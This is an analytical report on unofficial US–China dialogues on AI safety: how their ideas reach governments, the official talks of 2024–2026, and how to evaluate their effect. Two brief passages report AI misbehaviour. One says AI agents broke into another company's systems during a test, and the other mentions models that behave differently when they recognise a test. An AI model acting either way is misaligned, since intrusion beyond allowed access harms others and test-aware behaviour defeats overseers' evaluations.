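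Ideas from a dialogue can shape government policy without being negotiated between governments. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, expects the most important measures on AI safety to be domestic ones for now. He doubts that either government would adopt a rule in return for the other's promise to do the same. If he is right, a delegate who learns a good way to test AI models could do more by explaining it to a standards body than to a diplomat. In China, two organisations under the internet regulator published a framework in 2025 that lists extreme risks such as loss of human control, and standards writers are now working from it. A testing method that reached those writers could become part of a Chinese standard without any agreement with the United States.

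Experts can also affect the political climate by writing for readers at home. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises several articles that Chinese scholars published around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The articles gave officials arguments for talking to the Americans, though they were not statements of policy. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, for example, argued that both countries may become less secure if each seeks safety through a technological lead. But she also said that China would not accept risk assessments defined by the United States alone.

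Semi-official meetings can help in the same way even when they are not about AI. A week before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Communist Party's International Department held a political dialogue in Beijing with representatives of American parties and business, according to UA.News' *China and US hold political dialogue ahead of APEC summit* (2026). The reported remarks were general appeals for stable relations. They may have been useful mainly for showing Chinese officials that contact with Americans was acceptable that month.

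But leaders affect the mood of the dialogues at least as much as the reverse. Beran told KPBS that the National Committee was waiting to see what the two presidents said about AI at their September summit, so it could use their words to open discussion at its next meeting. It is therefore hard to credit a dialogue with creating a friendlier mood.

### Briefings

Ideas mostly reach governments through briefings. The organisers write a summary for officials, arrange private meetings or hold a round table in Washington. Former officials do some of the briefing informally. One delegate to the INHR–CACDA talks, quoted by Founders Pledge, said that people like him "can just go talk to our old colleagues and basically debrief over a beer". He hoped the same thing happened on the Chinese side, where American delegates usually do not see the process.

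A briefing can fail because the official has no authority over the subject or moves to another job before acting on it. Ruhl therefore advises funders to ask organisers for a transfer plan before paying for a meeting. He does not recommend funding dialogues with no connection to policymaking, because scientists who only want to solve a technical problem can do that at an ordinary conference.

Delegates can also advise each other on when to make an official approach. Evangelista found that Cold War scientists helped one another coordinate policy across borders, and Ruhl applies this to official talks. If a government becomes receptive to a proposal it ignored months earlier, a delegate from that country can tell the other side, which might not otherwise know.

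### Trial balloons and the military talks of 2022–2023

A trial balloon starts as an idea inside a government. After China cut off military talks in 2022, Beran recalled, American officials used Track Two dialogues to float possible terms for new talks before negotiating formally. At their 2023 summit in Woodside, California, Biden and Xi agreed to restore the talks.

By the spring of 2023 the Biden administration was publicly stressing the need for open channels of communication, so China already knew that the United States wanted to talk. The United States still needed to learn which terms China could accept. If it had openly proposed a meeting of defence ministers and China had refused, a later offer of talks between more junior officers would have looked like a retreat. An unofficial delegate could mention both possibilities over lunch, and neither government would have to answer in public.

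The benefit is easy to see with invented numbers. An official thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other government will accept her proposal. Acceptance would be worth 10 points to her own government, and a public refusal would cost it 10. If she proposes it openly, the average result is

(0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 10) = −2,

so she says nothing. Instead, she has the idea floated in a Track Two dialogue, where the other side's delegates predict their government's answer correctly 80 per cent of the time. She makes the proposal only if they are encouraging. The average result is now

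(0.4 × 0.8 × 10) − (0.6 × 0.2 × 10) = 2.

If the delegates were right only 60 per cent of the time, the average result would be zero, the same as if she had stayed silent. A trial balloon is therefore useful only when the listeners know their government's thinking fairly well. It also has to stay private, because a leak could do as much harm as a refusal.

Beran was in a position to know what the Americans did because of her post at the National Security Council, but she was also about to take over an organisation that runs Track Two dialogues. She does not say which dialogues the Americans used, what the Chinese participants answered, or whether the final terms resembled the ones the Americans had floated. Her account is good evidence that officials used the channel deliberately and found it useful. It is weaker evidence that the talks would have stayed closed without it, because the two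 governments could still negotiate formally and both presidents could settle the matter in person. Trial balloons also do little for a scholar whose idea no official has asked for.

### The dilemma of independence

Organisers of Track Two dialogues cannot get the full benefit of both access to officials and freedom to propose ideas. A delegate who regularly talks to a minister can get an idea heard but has to avoid embarrassing the minister, while an independent scholar can propose anything but may find that no official wants to hear it.

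The conflict matters because Ruhl hopes that outside experts will correct group-think inside governments. They can do this only if they sometimes disagree with officials. If a ministry chooses the delegates and approves what they say, it will probably hear its own opinions back. Trial balloons make the problem worse. Once participants know that officials sometimes test ideas through delegates, they may mistake any new idea for a government position, and careful delegates will then offer fewer new ideas.

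Xiao writes that experts need places where they can disagree and compare methods without political or regulatory trouble for themselves, their institutions or their companies. She wants researchers to be able to attend without worrying that it will make later travel or academic exchanges more difficult. She notes that Chinese and American researchers now have fewer chances to meet, and suggests online platforms or meetings in third countries. A neutral venue protects participants from some pressures, but not from pressure by their own employers or governments after they return home.

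Some organisers deal with the dilemma by involving government more closely as the work proceeds. Independent experts can start with an open discussion and write down several options. Former officials can then judge which ones a ministry might accept, and serving officials can join as observers near the end. This sequence keeps serving officials from ruling out ideas too early, but former officials may still do so. Practitioners sometimes call a dialogue "hard" Track Two when it works closely alongside official negotiations.

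Other organisers accept one side of the dilemma. IDAIS scientists can ask for a ban on dangerous AI systems because they do not need a ministry to approve every sentence. The delegates who wrote test standards for military AI discussed their plans with the Pentagon beforehand, and their proposals were much more modest.

### Washington and Beijing

Ideas can reach the American government in many ways. Think-tank scholars move in and out of government jobs, several departments work on AI, and members of Congress hold hearings. A delegate who fails at one office can try another. But no single official can commit the others to a proposal, and an official who likes it may still support policies that undermine it.

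In November 2026, for example, Treasury Secretary Bessent was preparing official talks with China on AI when the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Trump met Xi three days later. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes divisions within the administration over the restrictions, but also reports that the Treasury had helped to draft them. Anyone who had persuaded the Treasury to talk to China about AI safety would have succeeded in getting the idea to government and still seen relations get worse that week.

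Treaties face a further obstacle in the Senate. Ruhl notes that Republican presidents have found it easier to get treaties ratified, supposedly because Democratic senators tend to support arms control whoever proposes it, while Republicans vote along party lines. If organisers brief only one party, the Senate may therefore block a treaty years after they persuaded the government to pursue it.

Outsiders may still be able to influence policy in Beijing, even though the Communist Party controls it and foreigners cannot lobby freely. Evangelista expected outsiders to have less influence in the Soviet Union than in the United States, but he concluded the opposite. Power was so concentrated in the Politburo and the general secretary that a new idea needed only a few supporters at the top. Once the general secretary accepted it, reformers could overcome strong opposition from the party, the military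 and industry, whereas an American president who accepts an idea still has to deal with Congress.

Ruhl thinks the argument may apply to China because its party-state was modelled on the Soviet one and because Xi has concentrated power further. But he calls this a major uncertainty, and there are several reasons for doubt.

A centralised system lets a leader either impose an idea or block it. The Soviet moderates who relied on Western colleagues won their most important debates only under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted new ideas on security. Earlier leaders had the same power but chose differently. Evangelista's cases may therefore show the value of a receptive leader more than that of a centralised system.

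Reaching people with power is also difficult. Sheehan, who works on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, finds that the people best placed to engage with Americans "often don't hold real power within the system". Those with power often lack the experience or the wish to deal with foreigners. He also shows that many organisations work on AI below the top leadership, and the table adapts his account of four.

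| Chinese body | Role in AI policy | Ideas it could use | Why an idea might stop there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Writes and enforces most binding rules; has models tested before release | Tests and standards for advanced models | It mainly controls content at home and has little experience with foreign officials |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Coordinates AI policy between ministries | Proposals that affect several ministries | Its coordinating role has never been made public, and nobody outside knows how well it works |
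| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises leaders on the direction of science | Warnings about long-term risks | It now has only an indirect part in regulation |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Leads diplomacy on AI | Terms for an international agreement | Other bodies write the domestic rules |

A Chinese delegate from a foreign policy institute may have excellent contacts in one part of the government and none in another. If the dialogue has produced a testing method, it may therefore never reach the people who could use it.

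Sheehan's account of CnAISDA, the Chinese AI safety association, shows how the Chinese government handled an idea from abroad. In 2024, foreign experts told their Chinese contacts that China would need a safety institute to be considered for a new international network. Chinese specialists who cared about safety began to press for one. The bureaucracy debated the idea through late summer and autumn, and Sheehan heard that agencies competed for control. The government settled on an association of existing organisations, apparently under the National Development and Reform Commission.

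The idea did get through within about a year, but the result looks like a bargain between agencies, with no sign that a leader overruled them. The question may have been too small to interest Xi, so this does not refute Evangelista. But it suggests that most ideas from AI dialogues, which are also small, will have to win approval from the ordinary bureaucracy. The advantage Evangelista describes would apply mainly to the few that reach the top leadership.

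### The official talks since 2024

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States. They treated the meeting as a way to manage specific risks and complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led for China, which suggests that Beijing cared at least as much about steadying the relationship. The Chinese objected to American chip controls and wanted the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance. Both sides called the talks constructive but announced no joint projects or new rules.

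Brookings said at the time that its Track Two dialogue with Tsinghua would continue alongside the official one and look for subjects the governments could work on. But the diplomats went to Geneva without an agreed agenda, as Hass complained. Either they had not received the Track Two delegates' work or they were not ready to use it.

The presidents' statement on nuclear weapons followed in November 2024. After that, the governments held no formal discussion of AI risks until 2026. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration, after taking office, as lukewarm about a safety dialogue and more interested in chips and computing power. The unofficial meetings continued, and in October 2025 the digital economy dialogue asked both governments for official talks on AI safety. A scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences made the same request at Davos in January 2026.

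Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue between their governments. Trump was not enthusiastic about its purpose, and told Fox News that it was hard to propose guardrails "when we are competing with each other". Bessent was keener, and told CNBC that the two countries would work out how to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He also mentioned the sudden progress of American models, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos. One of China's leading foreign policy institutes also cited Mythos that month when it argued for cooperation. The new models probably did more than any Track Two dialogue to get officials' attention, though the experts could explain what the models meant.

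Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about 18 weeks to happen. On 20 September 2026, he and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams also discussed AI. China's commerce ministry counted this as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

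A few days later, at Xi's summit with Trump in Washington, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry continued to call the talks the China-US AI Dialogue, even though American and Chinese experts had spent years explaining their terms to each other.

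Bessent described his plans on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which also convenes Track Two dialogues. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more communication on AI risks and said that AI must stay under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

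Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions: that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that no major military operation should start without a human. A drone that chose its own target during a minor skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. The governments put neither version in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so negotiators have no agreed text to interpret.

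The exchange due by November had not taken place by 24 November. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News group, gave the date as 27 November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri published on 24 November, treated the meeting as upcoming and proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A week earlier, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) had found no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

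### Did the experts' ideas get through?

The official agenda of late 2026 looks a lot like what unofficial experts had recommended. On 12 May, just before the Beijing summit, Xiao advised the governments to avoid a sweeping framework. She suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents, and both became part of the official plan. Her ideas could plausibly have reached the Chinese government through her institute's work for its ministries.

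The similarity could have other explanations. States that fear accidents often set up hotlines, and officials don't need a scholar to suggest one. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of the American company Hugging Face during a test, after which an incident channel would have occurred to many people. Xiao may also have known what her government was considering and recommended measures it already liked. A record of what officials read before September would be better evidence for distinguishing these possibilities than the similarity is.

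The choice of negotiators is a problem for the older AI dialogues. Brookings and Tsinghua built theirs around people with experience of defence and foreign affairs, such as Kahl and Fu Ying, but the official talks are now led by Bessent and He, who mainly handle the economy and trade. A former Pentagon official can easily reach his old colleagues, but they may not be writing the agenda. Organisations with economic dialogues, including the National Committee and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, could now be better placed to reach the negotiators.

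Unofficial experts can still help with the details that the presidents left out. At a Brookings discussion in October 2026, Kyle Chan of its China centre suggested starting the incident channel with "selective sharing", in which each side shares limited information about worrying events, some of it already public. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) also reports Sheehan's view that technical exchanges could improve safety without binding limits, for instance exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thought it too early for arms control and preferred standards and guidelines. These suggestions are easier to pass to governments because they are modest; an official could, for example, adopt Chan's plan without asking a president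 to change his mind.

### When governments change or stop talking

Ruhl argues that Track Two can preserve progress when an election changes the government. In his example, official and unofficial talks on a dangerous technology make progress for two years. The American president then loses to someone with no interest in the talks. The unofficial dialogue continues, and some of the officials who lost their jobs join it. Four years later their party returns to power, and diplomats do not have to start again. He compares this with a shadow cabinet, the group of opposition politicians in some parliaments who prepare to take over ministries.

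The period from 2024 to 2026 was a reasonable test of whether unofficial dialogues can preserve progress when official talks stop, and the results were mixed. Brookings and Tsinghua kept meeting, so experts in the two countries maintained their working relationships and finished more of their glossaries. There is much less evidence that the new official dialogue picked up where the old one had stopped. Different departments took charge on both sides, and they made AI part of the trade talks.

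Part of the reason may be that the Trump administration is less interested in Track Two, as some participants told KPBS. Those participants would like more attention, and Beran and Kahl both served under Biden. But their complaint fits a weakness in Ruhl's plan, which is that a new administration is least inclined to consult former officials who are keeping its predecessor's work alive. These officials may be almost useless until after the next election, when they could become very useful. Dialogues that include respected members of both parties would have less of this problem, if organisers can persuade them to attend.

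Four years is also a long time in AI. A draft limit on missiles would still make sense after one presidential term, but a procedure for testing chatbots might not help much with AI agents that write software and work together in large groups. Delegates can preserve an agreement on principles, or the habit of working together, more easily than a technical text, which they would have to keep revising even while the government was not reading it.

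The politics that stop official meetings sometimes stop unofficial ones too. The US–China nuclear talks stopped for several years when the Pentagon withdrew its money. Chinese participants need permission to attend, so Beijing can stop official and unofficial talks at once, and Ruhl accepts that a hostile American administration could make dialogues with China difficult to hold. Chan thinks official talks matter partly because they give Chinese participants a "green light from the top". If so, unofficial talks will be most constrained when official talks have stopped, which is when supporters most want to rely on them.

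The military talks of 2022 and 2023 support the claim better, but the administration that wanted them was still in office and using the dialogues. Track Two seems better at helping governments get past an interruption that at least one of them wants to end than at outlasting a government that has lost interest.

### The risk of crossing official policy

Former officials who keep talking to a rival country can appear to be conducting their own foreign policy. The US Logan Act penalises unauthorised diplomacy, so Ruhl advises organisers to state clearly that they are unofficial. He notes that other countries may have similar laws.

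Participants can reduce the danger by explaining and exploring instead of bargaining. A former official can safely tell Chinese delegates why Congress would oppose a concession on chips. If she advised them to refuse the president's offer and wait for a better one from his successor, she would come much closer to what the act forbids. She would also strengthen the case of anyone in the White House who already suspected the dialogues were disloyal.

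A dialogue can also damage official talks without breaking any law. Suppose American diplomats plan to ask China to report every serious AI incident within a day, but American scholars suggest three days at a meeting the week before. The Chinese negotiators might reasonably conclude that Washington would settle for three. The scholars could avoid this by telling the diplomats their agenda in advance. They would not need approval, though an official who knows the agenda could ask them to drop an item.

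## Evidence that Track Two dialogues produce cooperation

To show that a dialogue caused two governments to cooperate, an evaluator has to know what they would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Medical researchers deal with the same problem by giving a drug to randomly chosen patients and comparing them with the rest. No one can assign dialogues to rival states this way, and there are too few rival great powers for random assignment to help much. Evaluators can only compare conflicts with and without unofficial talks, or reconstruct one case in enough detail to see why each government acted as it did.

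Track Two dialogues lack good records. A dialogue's conveners know the most about it, but they need money for the next one and so have a reason to promote it. Ruhl concedes that self-promotion makes some claimed successes hard to judge. For *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, Paffenholz and Hashem (2022) interviewed people involved in talks on the wars in Yemen and Syria. One interviewee did not know how anyone could trace an effect to unofficial talks, because "there are so many iterations of an idea".

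Dialogues also tend to be more common when governments already want an agreement. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, counted 79 unofficial Israeli–Palestinian initiatives between 1992 and 2004. During the roughly seven years of the Oslo peace process, 28 of them aimed to produce ideas for a political agreement. Only nine did in the four years after it collapsed, a drop from about four a year to just over two. Initiatives that aimed only to improve relationships numbered 14 in each period. Official progress would therefore be greater in years with more dialogues, even if the dialogues had contributed nothing to it.

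### Böhmelt's study of mediation

In *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, Böhmelt (2010) made the first statistical comparison of official and unofficial mediation across a large number of cases. A mediator is a third party who helps the sides in a conflict negotiate, and may be a state, an international organisation, a private group or an individual. Böhmelt's book *International Mediation Interaction* (2011) has a chapter on the same question and uses the International Conflict Management data, which covers civil wars and wars between states.

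Böhmelt argues that a mediator's success depends on leverage and resources, such as a powerful state's ability to offer aid or threaten sanctions, which a university lacks. As he expected, official mediation tended to be the most effective kind, but official and unofficial mediators together could do better than either alone. Ruhl estimates that the combination succeeds about 1.2 times as often as official mediation alone, which would mean 36 successes for every 30.

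Mediators do not choose their conflicts at random, so Böhmelt used a Heckman selection model. It jointly estimates which conflicts receive mediation and how well mediation works in them, correcting the second estimate for hidden factors that affect both. The correction addresses why some conflicts have a mediator and others have none, but it does not by itself explain why some have both official and unofficial mediators.

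An invented example shows why that matters. In it, official mediation succeeds in 60 per cent of easy conflicts and 20 per cent of hard ones. Unofficial mediators make no difference to the outcome, but they join easy conflicts more often.

| | Easy conflicts | Hard conflicts | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official mediators only | 40, of which 24 succeed | 60, of which 12 succeed | 36 out of 100 |
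| Official and unofficial mediators | 60, of which 36 succeed | 40, of which 8 succeed | 44 out of 100 |

The combination appears to do better by a factor of about 1.2 (44/36), but this comparison could be biased in either direction. Mediators are especially likely to enter intense civil wars and stalemates, and if unofficial mediators took on the worst of these, a simple comparison would understate their usefulness. Ruhl calls this kind of correlation weak evidence and does not rely on it.

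It is also unclear how well a result about wars applies to AI. The United States and China are not at war, and their experts usually meet without a mediator. If the result does apply, it supports dialogues that run alongside official talks more than dialogues held while the governments are not speaking.

### Case studies, including failures

Case studies can trace an idea from a meeting to a government, but researchers often choose successful cases. *Assessing the Contingency Model of Third-Party Intervention in Successful Cases of Prenegotiation* (2007) compares five cases in which outsiders helped to prepare for formal talks, all of them successful. A researcher can learn from them what successful efforts had in common, but not whether failed efforts had it too. Nan, Druckman and El Horr (2009), in *Unofficial international conflict resolution*, analysed 24 cases, still a small number for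 conflicts that differ in so many ways.

Çuhadar and Dayton avoided this problem by listing every Israeli–Palestinian initiative they could find. They also asked 39 practitioners how their work was supposed to bring about change, and many answers were vague. One practitioner thought inviting only members of the elite was the best way to influence negotiations. Another preferred technical experts with political connections, and a third wanted journalists. Çuhadar and Dayton found that nobody had tested these beliefs. Most practitioners chose their participants carefully but had little idea how those people would change policy. Few coordinated with other dialogues, partly because they were competing for the same donors.

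One Israeli organisation that held a dialogue on the future of Jerusalem did have a plan, and it passed information to the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000. The mediators tried out some of its ideas in the negotiations, but the summit ended without an agreement. The dialogue did almost everything that advocates of Track Two recommend, yet an evaluator who looked only for signed agreements would conclude that it had achieved nothing.

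Çuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, closely examined four initiatives on Jerusalem and water. They influenced how the negotiations went more than what the negotiators agreed. In the one case where she found that a dialogue affected the outcome, the organisers had carried out their plan for transferring its results to the negotiations well, the negotiators were open to outside information, and the political leaders were willing to act. Organisers control only the first of these conditions. Transfer also suffered when people or ideas from the dialogue reached one side's negotiators but not the other's. AI dialogues could easily have this problem, since American delegates rarely know what their Chinese counterparts report or to whom.

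Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), published by RAND, compares security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia. About 750 people, some 200 of them from the military, took part in roughly 100 Middle Eastern meetings during the 1990s. Kaye concludes that such dialogues rarely lead to dramatic policy changes, but that they taught a large group of influential people the basic concepts of arms control, which few in either region had known before. She also credits them with influencing parts of the peace treaty between Israel and Jordan.

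The dialogues in South Asia went further. India and Pakistan officially adopted several measures that unofficial groups had discussed first, including advance notice of ballistic missile tests and military exercises. Kaye thinks the public in South Asia was more receptive to reconciliation, and the two governments had resumed their peace process. It is therefore hard to say how much of the difference the dialogues caused.

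Kaye also reports that some participants came away with a worse opinion of their adversary, and that participants had trouble spreading their ideas beyond the people who attended. Unofficial channels were hardest to open when regional tensions were highest and the channels were most needed.

In Yemen and Syria, most attempts to influence the official negotiations failed. Paffenholz and Hashem blame this mainly on the negotiations, which had stalled and left little to influence. Their interviewees mentioned some successes, but could give few details and were often cynical about the results. Paffenholz and Hashem suggest that it may be futile to keep passing ideas to a stalled process. Nobody in Yemen or Syria had yet seen a text written during a deadlock become useful later, though supporters of the AI dialogues could answer that such a text could still be used when conditions improve.

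### Process tracing

Process tracing is a way to judge what caused a single event. The researcher lists the steps by which the supposed cause would have produced the event, then looks for the evidence each step should have left.

A hoop test looks for evidence that must be present if a claim is true. For example, if a government got an idea from a dialogue, the delegates must have discussed it before the government adopted it. A claim has to pass the test to stay in consideration, but many false claims can pass it too.

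Other evidence would be hard to explain if the claim were false, such as a minister's note that she took a clause from a delegate's paper. Looking for this kind of evidence is called a smoking-gun test. Finding the note would almost prove the claim, but the claim could be true even if there is no note.

The table uses invented probabilities for a claim that the researcher starts out thinking is 50 per cent likely to be true.

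| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | New estimate if found | New estimate if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |

A claim that passes the hoop test but has no smoking gun has about a 56 per cent probability of being true, hardly higher than before the tests. Most claims about the AI dialogues are in this position. Secrecy also makes the absence of documents less informative, because outsiders would find little whether a claim was true or false.

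The Oslo Accords, in which Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) agreed in 1993 on limited Palestinian self-government, are probably the most famous success of unofficial diplomacy. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) uses them to introduce readers to the subject. According to Çuhadar and Dayton, the process began with Norwegian-sponsored meetings between Israeli academics and people affiliated with the PLO.

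These meetings satisfy the obvious necessary conditions for having led to the agreement, since they took place before the official negotiation and the participants could reach both leaderships. The participants had drafted a declaration by the spring of 1993, a senior Israeli official joined them only in May, and officials then finished the text through the same channel. This sequence would be very hard to explain if the unofficial talks had been irrelevant.

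The two sides might have reached an agreement without these meetings. Israeli and Palestinian delegations were holding official talks in Washington at the same time, and leaders who wanted a deal could have opened another secret channel. The PLO's participants also answered to its leadership, so the meetings were unofficial mainly on the Israeli side.

Supporters also credit Kelman's workshops, but the evidence for this is weaker. The workshops began well before the Norwegian meetings and included people close to both leaderships. These facts make a contribution possible but don't prove it. One of the main accounts of the workshops' contribution is an article by Kelman himself.

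The negotiations that followed Oslo broke down in 2000, and a Palestinian uprising began. Some observers think the negotiators relied too much on secret talks and did too little to win public support. Çuhadar and Dayton want more research before accepting this view, because they found 11 initiatives for ordinary people during the peace process. But an evaluator should still ask whether governments kept an agreement after signing it.

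In the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Founders Pledge lists the deal, in a single line, among the official agreements that grew out of Track Two dialogues. American and Iranian experts had been meeting unofficially before the deal, as the claim requires, but that alone doesn't show that their meetings led to it.

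Conclusive evidence that the dialogues led to the deal might be a dated paper from one of those meetings that proposed a limit neither government had considered, together with a negotiator's record that cited it. Founders Pledge mentions no such evidence. The deal also has a good explanation that does not involve Track Two. Sanctions were hurting Iran's economy, Iranians elected a president in 2013 who wanted to ease them, and American and Iranian officials negotiated secretly in Oman. Unofficial experts may still have helped with technical details or introduced future negotiators to one another, but the claim that their dialogues led to the deal is unproven.

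### The claimed successes compared

The table grades how strongly each success that supporters have claimed for Track Two can be attributed to a dialogue. The attribution is strong if documents or several independent witnesses trace the result to a dialogue. It is moderate if there is good evidence that a dialogue reached or served a government, but the government might well have acted anyway. It is weak if the claim rests on timing, similar wording or the word of someone with a stake in it.

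| Claimed success | Main evidence | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Kennedy and Khrushchev discussed the black boxes; the treaty did not use them | Moderate for the negotiations, weak for the treaty |
| US opening to China after 1969 | Kissinger heard of Soviet fears through Pugwash contacts | Weak |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Soviet scientists changed their minds; their leaders had other motives | Moderate |
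| Oslo Accords, 1993 | Norwegian meetings turned into the official negotiation | Strong |
| Oslo Accords, through Kelman's workshops | Earlier contact between people close to the leaders | Weak |
| Israel–Jordan peace treaty, 1994 | Kaye finds Track Two concepts in parts of the text | Moderate |
| India–Pakistan notification measures | Unofficial groups discussed them first | Moderate |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Unofficial meetings took place beforehand | Weak |
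| Calming of the 2020 war scare | One unnamed official; other channels carried the same warning | Weak |
| Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, 2021 | Scientists wrote the text and science academies endorsed it | Strong for the text; treaty members did not endorse it |
| US–China military talks, restored 2023 | Beran says officials floated ideas through dialogues | Moderate |
| Zhipu AI's safety pledge, 2024 | Its chief executive had signed an IDAIS statement | Weak |
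| US–China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Delegates had already agreed on the principle | Weak to moderate |
| China's AI safety association, 2025 | Its founding document has wording from IDAIS | Moderate for the wording, weak for its creation |
| Official US–China talks on AI, 2026 | Unofficial experts had recommended them | Weak |

No agreement between governments on AI has a strong link to a dialogue. In Oslo, the best case, the unofficial meeting became the negotiation. No AI dialogue has done this. The grades also don't measure how often Track Two works, because the table includes only cases in which someone claimed a success. To estimate a success rate, a researcher would have to count Oslo together with the other initiatives on Çuhadar and Dayton's list, most of which are little known.

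### The funder's arithmetic

A funder does not need strong evidence that dialogues produce cooperation if they are cheap and an agreement would be extremely valuable. Ruhl compares small philanthropic budgets with the vast sums governments spend on defence, and argues that a donor who shifts government priorities even slightly can do a great deal of good. He admits that his report only partly validates the theories of change it describes.

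As an illustration, ten sessions at $200,000 each, the middle of Ruhl's range, cost $2 million. Suppose that an agreement to prevent an AI disaster would be worth $1 billion. The dialogue breaks even if it raises the probability of an agreement by

$2 million / $1 billion = 0.002,

or 0.2 percentage points.

No available study could detect a small effect of Track Two dialogues on international agreements. If dialogues raised the share of cases that led to agreement from 10 to 10.2 per cent, a study would need more than 350,000 cases with a dialogue, and as many without, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The lack of statistical proof is therefore no reason to think the money spent on dialogues is wasted.

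A sceptic can reply that this reasoning would justify almost any spending. If the agreement is worth $100 billion, the break-even effect falls to 0.002 percentage points, and a donor could use the same argument to justify $2 million of newspaper advertisements. The argument also assumes that the effect is positive. A dialogue that leaves delegates more hostile, or undercuts an official negotiating position, might lower the chance of agreement by 0.2 percentage points, and no study could detect that either. Breaking even is also a low standard when the same $2 million could pay for research or domestic advocacy that might achieve more.

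The sceptic is right that the calculation proves nothing unless someone can defend the figure of 0.2 percentage points. One way to examine the figure is to divide it among the four links between the meeting and cooperation. If each link held 21 per cent of the time, and the governments would not have cooperated otherwise, the dialogue would add about 0.2 points, since 0.21 × 0.21 × 0.21 × 0.21 ≈ 0.002. That estimate is not absurd for a well-connected dialogue whose governments are willing to talk, but it is much too high for one whose delegates brief nobody. Organisers can observe the first two links, though not the final effect.

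### What AI dialogues could record

Before the first session, organisers could write down what they expect to change and ask each delegate a few specific questions in private. For a dialogue on testing AI models, they might ask which results should delay a release and how likely the other government is to accept a common test. Asking the same questions afterwards, and again a year later, would show whether anyone had changed their mind and in which direction. The earlier answers matter because delegates may later believe they have always held their present views.

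Organisers could also keep dated drafts of each proposal, noting which side suggested it and whether an official had asked for it. An evaluator could then tell whether an idea began in the dialogue or came from officials who wanted to test reactions to it. Such records might have settled much of the argument over the Lima statement.

Paffenholz and Hashem offer a form for recording transfer. It covers what the organisers want to pass on, to whom, and how, with separate columns for what they planned and what they achieved. The form lists 17 things that a dialogue might pass on, 11 possible recipients and 36 routes. For example, the organisers of a dialogue on military AI might plan to pass on a draft safety test to the office that tests new weapons, through a briefing by a former official. If the briefing never took place, the column for what they achieved would stay empty. Çuhadar and Dayton's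 interview questionnaire also covers what prevented a dialogue from having an effect and whether it had unexpected effects.

Interviewing the officials who received a briefing would help establish whether they had already heard the idea elsewhere. Someone other than the convener should conduct the interviews, because officials may credit the briefing out of politeness and the convener may interpret their answers in a way that supports its next grant application.

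Organisers with more good topics than time could choose among them at random. If ten proposals seemed equally promising and the delegates discussed five, an evaluator could later check whether governments had adopted more of those five than of the others. One dialogue would produce far too few cases to prove anything, but several dialogues using the same method could pool their results over ten years.

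Keeping these records could make delegates less frank. An independent archive could keep the records sealed for an agreed period and leave out who said what. Even so, a Chinese scholar whose private doubts leaked might lose permission to travel, so delegates would have to agree on the rules before the first meeting.
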